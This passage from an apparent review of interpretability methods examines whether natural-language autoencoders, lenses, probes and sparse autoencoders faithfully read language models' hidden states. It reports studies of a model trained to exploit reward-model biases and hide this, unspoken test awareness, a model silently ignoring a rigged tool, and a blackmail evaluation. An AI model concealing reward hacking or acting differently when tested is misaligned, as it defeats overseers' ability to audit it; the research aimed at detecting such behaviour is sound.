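Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, reject that assumption. A good reconstruction shows that the description contains enough information to identify the state, but a false description can also contain enough. For example, suppose the verbalizer writes "mentions King Jungjong" whenever a text is about Korean royal history. The reconstructor can learn to turn that phrase into a state for Korean royal history, so the reconstruction will be good even when the text never mentions Jungjong.

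Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found similar errors. For a text about Korean historical records, the description named the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a source the text didn't mention. When they had another model check many descriptions against the original texts, broad themes were right more often than names or quotations. The rate of false statements stayed roughly flat during training, even though the reconstructions improved. We would expect this if training rewards descriptions for identifying the state, not for being true.

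Reconstruction error gives some information about whether individual statements are true. Deleting a true statement from a description increased the error more, on average, than deleting a false one, but the results were too noisy to check a single statement this way. True statements were also more likely to reappear in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. The researchers therefore rely mainly on themes and on statements that recur. Repetition is only a partial safeguard, because a verbalizer with a consistent bias would repeat its mistakes too.

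*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) tested how well reconstruction separates true descriptions from false ones by comparing which of two descriptions produced a state closer to the original. The right description did so in all 320 comparisons with a description from a different conversation. It did so only 60.2% of the time when the alternative differed by one false statement, the kind of error a reader is least likely to notice. With 35 cases and a standard error of 6.7 points, that second result is hard to distinguish from chance. The study covers one released autoencoder and assumes that the verbalizer's original descriptions were true, which may not always be so.

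Denamganaï also checked whether the two copies had developed a private code, using words with meanings that a human reader would miss. Having an unrelated model rewrite the descriptions made little difference, so a private code was probably not the cause. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues likewise found only small losses after paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points or translating them into French. The descriptions seem to convey information through their ordinary meaning, even when some of their claims are false.

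Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, is subtitled "Turning Claude's thoughts into text". Šekrst and Geld object to this kind of wording because readers may treat a description as testimony. For instance, a regulator might take a description that mentions no bad intentions as evidence that the model has none.

### Did the state supply the words?

The rhyming couplet about the carrot shows that it can be hard to tell whether a description's content came from the hidden state or from the verbalizer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied their method to the newline after "grab it", where Lindsey and colleagues had found a planned rhyme in an earlier model. The description mentioned "rabbit" several times, but it also mentioned a "Foolish poetry!" heading and a request for help with rhymes, neither of which was in the prompt. The state could have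 encoded only that this was a playful verse about a carrot, and the verbalizer could have inferred "rabbit" from that.

The researchers tested the description by editing it. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", reconstructed a state from both the original and the edited description, and added the difference between the two states to the model's state at the newline. With a strong enough change, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit" and often ended it with "mouse" or "house". The intervention worked about half the time.

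This shows that the reconstructor can turn words into directions that affect the model. It is weaker evidence that "rabbit" was in the original state, since adding a "mouse" direction might make the model write "mouse" whatever the state contained. Replacing the whole state with the edited reconstruction had no effect in Opus 4.6, but it consistently produced "mouse" in Haiku 3.5 when done at the layer where earlier work had located the plan.

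In a second experiment, the edited descriptions did not contain the new output. The researchers asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number under a system prompt that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers then edited the descriptions to state that even numbers were penalised. Adding the resulting difference to the hidden state produced odd answers more often than adding a random vector did.

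The edited direction evidently carries information about the reward that affects the model's choice. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the model has a belief about the reward. Šekrst and Geld point out that a representation of the instructions, or a disposition towards one kind of output, would respond to the edit in the same way. The original behaviour also changed with small details of the prompt, and the researchers apparently couldn't reproduce it through Claude's public interface.

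The describing model's own knowledge was a particular problem in an auditing experiment. Researchers had trained a version of Haiku 3.5 on documents about a fictional Oxford study of reward models, which score a model's answers during training. The documents listed biases in those scores, and further training taught Haiku to exploit the biases and hide this. AI agents with a natural-language autoencoder could identify the cause of this behavior without seeing the training data. The autoencoder's descriptions sometimes named the Oxford study, even for prompts unrelated to it.

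But the verbalizer started as a copy of the same Haiku model, so it had also learned about the study, and the name could have come from its weights instead of the hidden state. This matters little to an auditor, because either source reveals what the model has learned. To make a claim about the hidden state, we would want to repeat the test with a verbalizer made from an ordinary copy of Haiku.

Work on the Taboo models comes close to this control. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) found that an autoencoder trained for a model can also describe lightly fine-tuned versions of it. They subtracted the original model's states from those of a secret-keeping model, which removes much of what the two have in common. The descriptions of these differences revealed the secret word for most of the models. A verbalizer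 made from the original model would have no information about the secret, so this is better evidence that the secret came from the states.

### Checking the description against other states

Another way to detect invented content is to check whether it appears in descriptions of states that shouldn't contain it. Some descriptions of Opus 4.6's states mentioned that it was being tested, although the model hadn't written this. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for such mentions in 50 coding conversations from ordinary use and found them in two, both about designing tests. But the rate of these mentions was above 5% on ten of 16 sets of test prompts, and on seven of those ten the model never wrote that it suspected a test.

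The mentions also became less common, or at least no more common, when the researchers made the test prompts more realistic. This is good evidence that the descriptions depend on the state. But as Šekrst and Geld argue, the state might represent only that a prompt is artificial or formatted like a benchmark, and the verbalizer could describe this as a suspicion of being tested.

*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) uses a more controlled comparison for a readout that ranks phrases. It keeps the list of candidate phrases fixed and swaps in a different hidden state. If the ranking hardly changes, it comes from the candidate phrases rather than the hidden state.

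A question can also introduce content into the answer. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues turned their verbalizers into question-answering oracles, rewording a question could shift the scores by about 10%. They found the oracles' inventions harder to recognise than the verbalizers', because an oracle can build a plausible answer around whatever the question suggests.

Descriptions can also leave out something the model has represented. In a test of whether Opus 4.6 would resort to blackmail, the model sometimes wrote that it suspected it was being tested, but the descriptions of tokens next to those words didn't mention suspicion.

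### Turning a hidden state into a picture

Some recent models generate both text and images. *The Elephant in the Question* (Braun, Rohrbach and Cavallaro, 2026) describes the V-Lens, a method that uses these models to turn hidden states into pictures. When asked which continent the biggest land animal lives on, the models answered "Africa" without mentioning elephants. The researchers then took the hidden state at "animal", inserted it in place of "thing" in the prompt "a photo of a thing", and got a picture of an elephant.

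The state usually comes from a different layer than the one where they insert it, so they adjust it first. If $\mu_\ell$ is the average state at the original layer and $\mu_R$ the average where they insert it, the inserted vector is

$$v = \mu_R + s_R \frac{D(h_\ell - \mu_\ell)}{\lVert D(h_\ell - \mu_\ell) \rVert}.$$

The matrix $D$ rescales each dimension to match its usual spread at the new layer, and $s_R$ sets the distance from the average. This corrects for differences in average and scale, but it can't undo a rotation. The V-Lens therefore still relies on the two layers using roughly the same dimensions for the same content.

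As a control, Braun and colleagues drew the word alone, without its hidden state from the question. Across three models, this produced the unnamed object in 3% of test questions, compared with 33% for the V-Lens. Inserting the state without any adjustment gave 25%, and adjusting it with an average Jacobian, as in the J-lens, gave 27%. Some details of the V-Lens matter a lot for particular models. When Braun and colleagues stopped subtracting the original layer's average, the BAGEL model's successes fell from 10 out of 35 to none.

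They also compared descriptions that ended in the same word, such as an animal with a long trunk and a plant with a thick trunk. Both pictures were right for only two to eight of 30 pairs, depending on the model, and for two of the four models this wasn't clearly better than chance. The method worked much better for words with two meanings, such as "seal". Both meanings appeared correctly in 12.5 to 15 of 20 cases (half points come from averaging over two word orders). So the pictures respond to context, but they show the meaning of a word more reliably than an object the text only describes.

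Braun and colleagues warn that failing to produce a picture of a concept does not prove that the state lacks it. For example, in "A candle and a sandwich were on the table. He ate it", "it" refers to the sandwich. Three of the models they tested often answered questions about such sentences correctly, but the pictures made from "it" usually showed the wrong object. The models may have stored the answer at another position, or in a form that the image generator couldn't use.

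Training these models to produce the right pictures raised the success rate from 2–11% to 86–94%. But it also changed how the models computed their hidden states, so the new pictures don't show what the states contained before training.

An object's absence from a picture is more informative if we know that the generator can draw the object from that layer. In the model Show-o2, pictures generated from the state just before the answer showed the unnamed object for 11 of 15 questions at layer 24, but for none at layer 27. At both layers, the state from a plain sentence that named the object gave the right picture every time. The object may have faded from the state by layer 27, or it may have been there in a different form from the one it takes when the model has just read its name.

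### Splitting a state into features

A sparse autoencoder doesn't ask a model to describe anything. It learns a large set of directions $d_i$ from the hidden states at a layer, and approximates each state as a sum of a few of them:

$$h \approx b + \sum_i f_i d_i .$$

Here $b$ is a constant vector, and most of the amounts $f_i$ are zero. Training rewards a close approximation and penalises using many directions at once. The method does not need the output head or coordinates shared between layers, but it assumes that a state's content lies along separate directions, only a few of which are active at a time.

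The directions, or features, come without labels. To label one, researchers usually collect the texts on which it is most active, then ask a person or a language model what the texts have in common. They can test the label by using it to predict where else the feature will be active. As Šekrst and Geld note, this test can't show whether the label describes what the feature does or something correlated with it.

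Researchers also often name a feature by applying the output head to its direction and listing the tokens whose scores it raises. This relies on the assumptions of the logit lens, even though the features were found without it. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) instead trains a language model to write a label from the direction, without example texts. These labels could include invented content, as descriptions of whole states can.

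A sparse autoencoder reads a state with simple operations, so it has less capacity than a language model to invent content, but it can show only the features it has learned. In the audit of the modified Haiku model, the autoencoder had a feature for chocolate in recipes, one of the model's odd preferences, but none for exploiting biased scores. Access to its features didn't reliably help the agents find the cause.

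An attribution graph estimates how much each feature contributes to later features and to the output. Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Austin" when asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Lindsey and colleagues made a graph for this question, in which a "Texas" feature contributes to the answer. When they replaced that feature with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

As in the rhyme experiment, the graph came from a trained replacement for parts of the model. Two models can give the same outputs while working differently inside, so a graph of the replacement may not describe the original. Šekrst and Geld argue that the Dallas experiment reduces this problem because the original model itself answered "Sacramento". The experiment doesn't remove the problem, because the features still come from the replacement.

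The two approaches can check each other. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem with the answer 491 and a calculation tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions of its hidden states suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the tool and relied on that answer. An attribution graph then showed that features for "ends with 91" were already active while the model was reading the problem, and that the model attended more strongly to this earlier answer than to the tool's result. The graph is much better support than a second description would have been, because the verbalizer had no part in producing it.

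## Whether the model uses what a readout shows

Several readouts can recover the same content from a hidden state even when the model does nothing with it. We therefore distinguish three properties. Content is decodable if a readout can recover it, used if changing it changes what the model does, and necessary for a task if the model can't do the task without it.

### Decodable, used and needed

Suppose a model has two routes to "eight" on the spider prompt. One reads the animal, here "spider", from the hidden state and adds 3 to the logit of its number of legs. The other responds directly to the words "legs" and "webs", adding 2 to the logit of "eight" and 1 to the logit of "six".

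| Hidden state | Logit of "eight" | Logit of "six" | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 5 | 1 | eight |
| "Spider" removed | 2 | 1 | eight |
| "Spider" replaced with "ant" | 2 | 4 | six |

The model uses "spider", since the replacement changes the answer, but it doesn't need "spider" on this prompt, since the removal leaves the answer unchanged. Someone who tried only the removal and looked only at the top answer might conclude that the model ignores "spider", even though the lead of "eight" has fallen from 4 to 1. Even without the first route, "spider" could still be decodable, for instance because the model computes which animal a text is about in case a later word depends on it.

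We test decodability by applying a readout to prompts that weren't used to fit it. A trained probe can also score well by memorising which label goes with which word. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes a check for this called a control task, in which researchers give each word a random label and see whether the probe can learn those labels too.

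We test whether the model uses the content by replacing it with an alternative and predicting the new output, as with "ant" and "six". We can also remove the content to test whether the model needs it. Elazar and colleagues used a probe to find the direction that encodes a feature, deleted that direction from the hidden states, and measured how much the model's performance changed.

The removal has to cover every copy of the intermediate result. In the arithmetic model that Liang and Pan studied, the answer position could get this result from any one of several earlier positions, so no single position was necessary. Blocking all of them at once reduced accuracy to 3.8%.

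Probes can decode information that a model doesn't need for its task. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) examined models trained on sequences of brackets, where a closing bracket has to match the most recent one still open. Probes could decode that bracket, the depth of the nesting and a measure of distance within it. Deleting the directions for depth and distance had almost no effect on performance, whereas stopping attention from reaching the most recent open bracket ruined it. The two interventions aren't strictly comparable, since one deletes a direction and the other blocks a connection, but the first result alone shows that the model didn't need the decodable directions for depth and distance.

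A single probe can also read both content that the model uses and content it doesn't use. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and Sinha, 2026) used a sparse autoencoder to split what a truth probe reads from Gemma-2-9B into features. Removing features that mattered to both the probe and the model changed up to 27% of the model's answers. Removing features of the same size that mattered only to the probe changed 6%, and removing random ones changed 1%. The probe's weights alone did not show which features the model used.

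A probe's accuracy also doesn't show where in the network the model uses the information the probe detects. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports that in Chameleon-7B, a model that handles both text and images, a probe worked almost perfectly at every layer, but interventions had by far their clearest effect at layer 5.

An intervention should change only the content that the claim is about. In one example, Lincroft and colleagues instead copy the whole state at "Tower" from their Eiffel Tower prompt into one about the Colosseum, which changes the model's answer from "Rome" to "Paris". Something in that state was enough to change the answer, but it could have been the "France" or the "Paris" that the logit lens showed there, or something the lens didn't show.

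### "Spanish" on a Spanish passage

Whether a model uses some content can depend on the task. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 short passages without naming the language, and set it several tasks on each. They then swapped the J-lens vector for the passage's language with the vector for another language. These are the results for one Spanish passage:

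| Task | Normal answer | After swapping "Spanish" for "French" |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | García Márquez | Hugo |
| Give its word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Give the currency used before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage switches languages | Yes | Yes |

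For the last task, the researchers had inserted a French sentence into the passage. If the model compared the names of the main and inserted languages, the swap should have hidden the difference, since both names would now be "French". The model still detected the difference.

Across eight passages, the name of the language appeared in the readout at similar rates whatever the task. Answers to questions about the language changed to match the swap on nearly every trial, while the continuations and the detection of switches hardly changed. Someone who saw only "Spanish" in the readout could not have told which answers depended on it. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) gives a similar warning about probes, since language is often easy to decode from a model's hidden states.

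However, Gurnee and colleagues made the swap only at the question positions, not in the passage. When the model continued the text, attention could still read the original Spanish words and whatever the model had stored there. The experiment therefore shows that the continuation doesn't depend on the representation of "Spanish" at the question positions. The model might still use the same representation at the passage positions. Making the swap at both sets of positions would test this.

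### A line length that the lens doesn't show

Models can also use content that a readout misses. For example, if every line of a text breaks after roughly the same number of characters, a model has to track the current line's length to continue the text properly.

Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 passages of this kind. When it only had to continue a passage, it broke the line in about the right place, but no numbers appeared in the J-lens readout at any position. When they asked for the length of a line, it answered "46", and numbers appeared at 20 positions. When they asked for the first letter of the count spelled out, it answered "F", and numbers appeared at more positions still, although it never had to output one.

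They also swapped every count in the forties for the corresponding count in the sixties, this time at all positions. The answer to the first question changed from "46" to "65", and the answer to the second from "F" to "S", but the line break stayed where it was. The results were similar across 11 passages.

The unchanged line break is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the readout contained no numbers for the swap to replace. The model breaks lines correctly, which requires tracking their length in some form, and this is better evidence that it uses a count. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2025), an earlier paper, found that Claude 3.5 Haiku represents the number of characters in the line so far as a position along a curve in the space of hidden states. A readout made for that curve can recover the count, but the J-lens cannot while the model is just continuing the text.

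A test of grammar gave a similar result. The researchers used a passage whose next word had to be an adjective. "Adjective" did not appear in the readout when the model only had to predict the word, but it appeared at three positions when the model was asked which part of speech would come next. The model still predicted an adjective in the first case, so it must have had the relevant information.

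Dehaene and colleagues compare this to how people can consciously attend to something they normally do automatically. On their reading, routine processing keeps its own record of line length, and a question causes the model to copy the number into a form that it can report and reason with. The results fit this description, but Gurnee and colleagues say they can't predict which tasks will depend on the J-space. They suggest that we could define an automatic task as one that doesn't depend on it. The claim that automatic tasks bypass the J-space would then be true by definition, and therefore uninformative.

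A model may have information and be using it even if the word for it is missing from a readout. One test is to ask a question that requires the information, such as a count, and apply the readout again. If the count appears only then, the model may have computed it to answer the question, so the test shows what the model can work out from the text but not necessarily what it was using before.

### English words in the middle layers

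*Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024) applied the logit lens to Llama 2 models on short tasks in other languages, such as translating the French word "fleur" into Chinese. In the middle layers, the lens often ranked the English word "flower" above the Chinese word, although neither the prompt nor the answer contained any English. The Chinese word ranked higher only in the last layers.

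Wendler and colleagues proposed that the middle layers use a concept space, in which a state represents the idea of a flower rather than a word in any particular language. This space lies closer to English than to other languages, probably because Llama 2 learned mostly from English text. The output head can only return tokens, so it gives the closest one, which is usually English. Wendler and colleagues preferred this interpretation to the more obvious one, that the model translates the French into English, processes it in English and translates the result into Chinese.

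Later work confirmed the pattern but left its interpretation unsettled. In *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) used the logit lens on sentences in French, German, Dutch and Mandarin. For words that carry much of a sentence's meaning, the states came close to the English word before the model produced the word in the sentence's language. They also found that steering vectors worked better when computed from English text than from text in the language the model was using.

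Schut and colleagues conclude that models make key decisions in a space closest to English. That conclusion is compatible with a concept space. The steering result would also follow if models represent concepts more consistently in English, the most common language in their training data. An English steering vector would then contain less noise, whichever language the later layers worked in.

Interventions with the J-lens raise the same problem. Gurnee and colleagues changed Sonnet 4.5's Chinese answer about the opposite of "small" by swapping the "big" direction for the "long" direction, so the model used those directions. But the labels "big" and "long" come only from the lens, and they depend on the text used to build it.

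For example, suppose one direction stands for the concept of bigness in every language. In English text, it raises the logit of "big" by 2, and in Chinese, it raises the logit of 大, the Chinese word for "big", by 2. If 90% of the text used to build the lens is in English and the rest is in Chinese, the average effects are 1.8 for "big" and 0.2 for 大. The lens will label the direction "big", and swapping it will change a Chinese answer, even though the concept isn't specific to English.

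We can get better evidence by changing the concept and the language separately. Lindsey and colleagues did this in Claude 3.5 Haiku, asking it for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Many of the features involved were active in all three languages. Replacing the features for "small" or for the request for an opposite changed the meaning of the answer, while replacing the features for the language changed the language of the answer. The shared features affected English output words more directly than words in other languages, which depended more on additional features for saying something in that language.

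This fits a concept space close to English better than literal translation through English words. The J-lens readout for the Chinese prompt is also consistent with such a space. It contained both "Chinese" and "big", as we would expect if the model represented the output language and the meaning separately. Training data also seem to matter. In *Beyond English-Centric LLMs* (2024), Zhong, Cheng and colleagues found that models trained on a lot of Japanese used both Japanese and English in their middle layers, as measured by the logit lens.

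A stricter test would use a property of the English word that the concept lacks, such as ambiguity. English uses "light" for the opposite of both "heavy" and "dark", while French uses "léger" and "clair". When the model translates "léger" into German, its middle-layer state could be replaced with the state for "clair". The translation should stay "leicht" if the middle layers held only the English word, but change to "hell" if they held concepts.

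### Right answers that later disappear

Sometimes a lens ranks the right answer first in the middle of the network, but the model outputs a wrong one. Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) studied this in *Overthinking the Truth*. They gave models a series of labelled examples, such as film reviews marked positive or negative, followed by a new one to label. In some prompts the example labels were wrong. Predictions read from the early layers were about equally accurate whether the labels were right or wrong. After a certain depth, accuracy was lower with wrong labels and kept falling from layer to layer.

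They traced part of the fall to attention heads in late layers that copied the wrong labels from the examples, and switching off these heads made the fall smaller. This is good evidence that the earlier layers held information the model could have used to get the right answer. But the late layers didn't necessarily make a mistake. If every positive review in the prompt is labelled "negative", then "negative" is a reasonable prediction of the label for the next positive review, even though it describes that review incorrectly.

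*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) makes a stronger claim about a simpler task. Datta, Marreddy and colleagues asked Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters how many times a letter appears in a word, as in "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is". The right answer was 1, 2 or 3, each equally often, and the models did little better than chance. The Qwen and Gemma models nearly always answered "1", while the Llama models spread their answers almost evenly.

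Yet linear probes recovered the right count from the hidden state at the end of the word more than 80% of the time in most layers, even when the model answered incorrectly. Datta and colleagues also report that the last layers push the model away from the correct answer. They conclude that the models often compute the right answer but suppress it before the output.

The probes don't establish the first half of that conclusion. The researchers trained them on labelled words for each letter and tested them on new words, which rules out memorising. But a state that records the spelling of "apple" contains enough information to count its p's, and a probe trained on p's could do the counting itself. We could check this by probing for the count of a letter that the prompt doesn't ask about. If that count is just as easy to decode, the state holds the word's spelling and not specifically the answer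 to the question.

To measure suppression, Datta and colleagues applied the logit lens to about 100 prompts that the model got wrong and tracked the gap

$$\Delta_p = P(\text{the model's answer}) - P(\text{the correct answer}).$$

At the last layer, this gap is always positive, because the researchers chose prompts on which the model preferred a wrong answer. The gap can also grow while the correct answer is becoming more likely. In this invented example, the correct answer is "2":

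| | "1" | "2" | "3" | Other tokens | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle layer | 1% | 1% | 1% | 97% | 0 points |
| Last layer | 60% | 25% | 15% | 0% | 35 points |

The probability of "2" has risen from 1% to 25%, but the gap has grown by 35 points. The later layers have only shifted probability toward small numbers, and most of all toward "1".

In Qwen2.5-3B, the final layer raised the probability of the model's usual answer, "1", by about 30%. It would presumably also raise "1" on the one third of prompts where "1" is correct, and would then appear to bring out the right answer. Measuring its effect on those prompts too would show whether it depends on the count or raises "1" regardless.

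Datta and colleagues also copied hidden states between prompts and found an attention head in Qwen's final layer that worked against the correct answer. This is more direct evidence of opposition inside the model. But they used only prompts where the model already favoured the correct count over the other likely ones, so the experiment doesn't explain the failures. They didn't test whether removing the late components corrects the wrong answers.

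It may also be normal for late layers to lower an answer's score. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found in *The Hydra Effect* that late MLPs tend to lower the score of whichever token is currently the most likely. This could be why a right answer loses some probability near the end, and the same could happen on prompts that the model gets right.

*Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) more directly compares a model's "yes" or "no" with a linear probe's reading of a hidden state from the same run. For each pair of things, researchers asked the model whether the first causes the second and whether the second causes the first. They kept both versions of a question in the same split of the data and checked the probe against shuffled labels. These are good precautions, but the probe still learned from labelled examples how to turn the state into an answer. The finding that models encode the direction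 of cause without expressing it could mean that the rest of the network never learned how to turn that state into an answer.

Whether a model "knew" an answer depends on what it could do with the information. When the researchers swapped the count on the line-length task, two different answers changed, so it makes sense to say the model knew the length once they had asked. For the number of p's in "apple", we would want something similar, such as a decoded count that determines whether the model says the word has more p's than l's. Without such an effect, "the model knew the count" only means that a probe could compute it.

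### What interventions can get wrong

An altered state may be unlike any the model normally produces. After a swap from "spider" to "ant", the state may still contain everything else the model has inferred about the animal, such as that it spins webs. No ordinary text would lead to that combination, so the model's response to it may not show how it handles text about ants or spiders.

Removing content by setting it to zero can cause a different problem. Suppose one number in the hidden state is close to 5 on every prompt, and later layers use it as a constant. Setting it to zero could ruin the model's performance, even though it carries almost no information about any particular prompt. Setting it to its average would leave the model almost unaffected. Researchers who test only with zero may conclude that the task depends on information in that number, when the later layers need only a value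 in the usual range.

For this reason, researchers often compare an intervention with a random change of the same size. When Gurnee and colleagues removed J-space content while Sonnet 4.5 was describing its stream of consciousness, the model's language became much more detached and mechanical, whereas other changes of the same size had little effect. But a random direction can be too easy a comparison, because in a space with thousands of dimensions it may barely overlap with anything the later layers use. A direction that the model uses for something else would be a harder test. The features that Tiwari and colleagues found to matter only to their probe are closer to this, and removing them had more effect than removing random ones.

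Other layers may also compensate for a change. McGrath and colleagues found that when they removed one attention layer, a later one often increased its contribution and partly made up for the loss. If removing a layer has little effect, the layer may therefore be unimportant, or the model may normally use it but have a backup that becomes active only when the layer is removed.

Later layers can also spread a change into places the researchers didn't touch. Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and then name it. When they swapped the part of the item's representation outside the J-space for that of another item, the new item entered the model's top five answers on 5% of trials. That fell to zero when they held the relevant J-space coordinates at their normal values. As on the two-step prompts, the swap seems to have worked by making later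 layers write the new item into the J-space.

Holding values fixed in this way prevents later layers from undoing a change or passing it on, but it also makes the states more artificial, because the model can no longer adjust them to fit the rest of the text. A change at a single layer is closer to normal operation, but later layers can compensate for it more easily. If "ant" leads to "six" both when researchers insert it once and when they hold it in place, neither problem is likely to explain the result. If it works only when they hold it in place, later layers may have been correcting the single insertion, or the sustained change may have forced an answer the model would not otherwise give.
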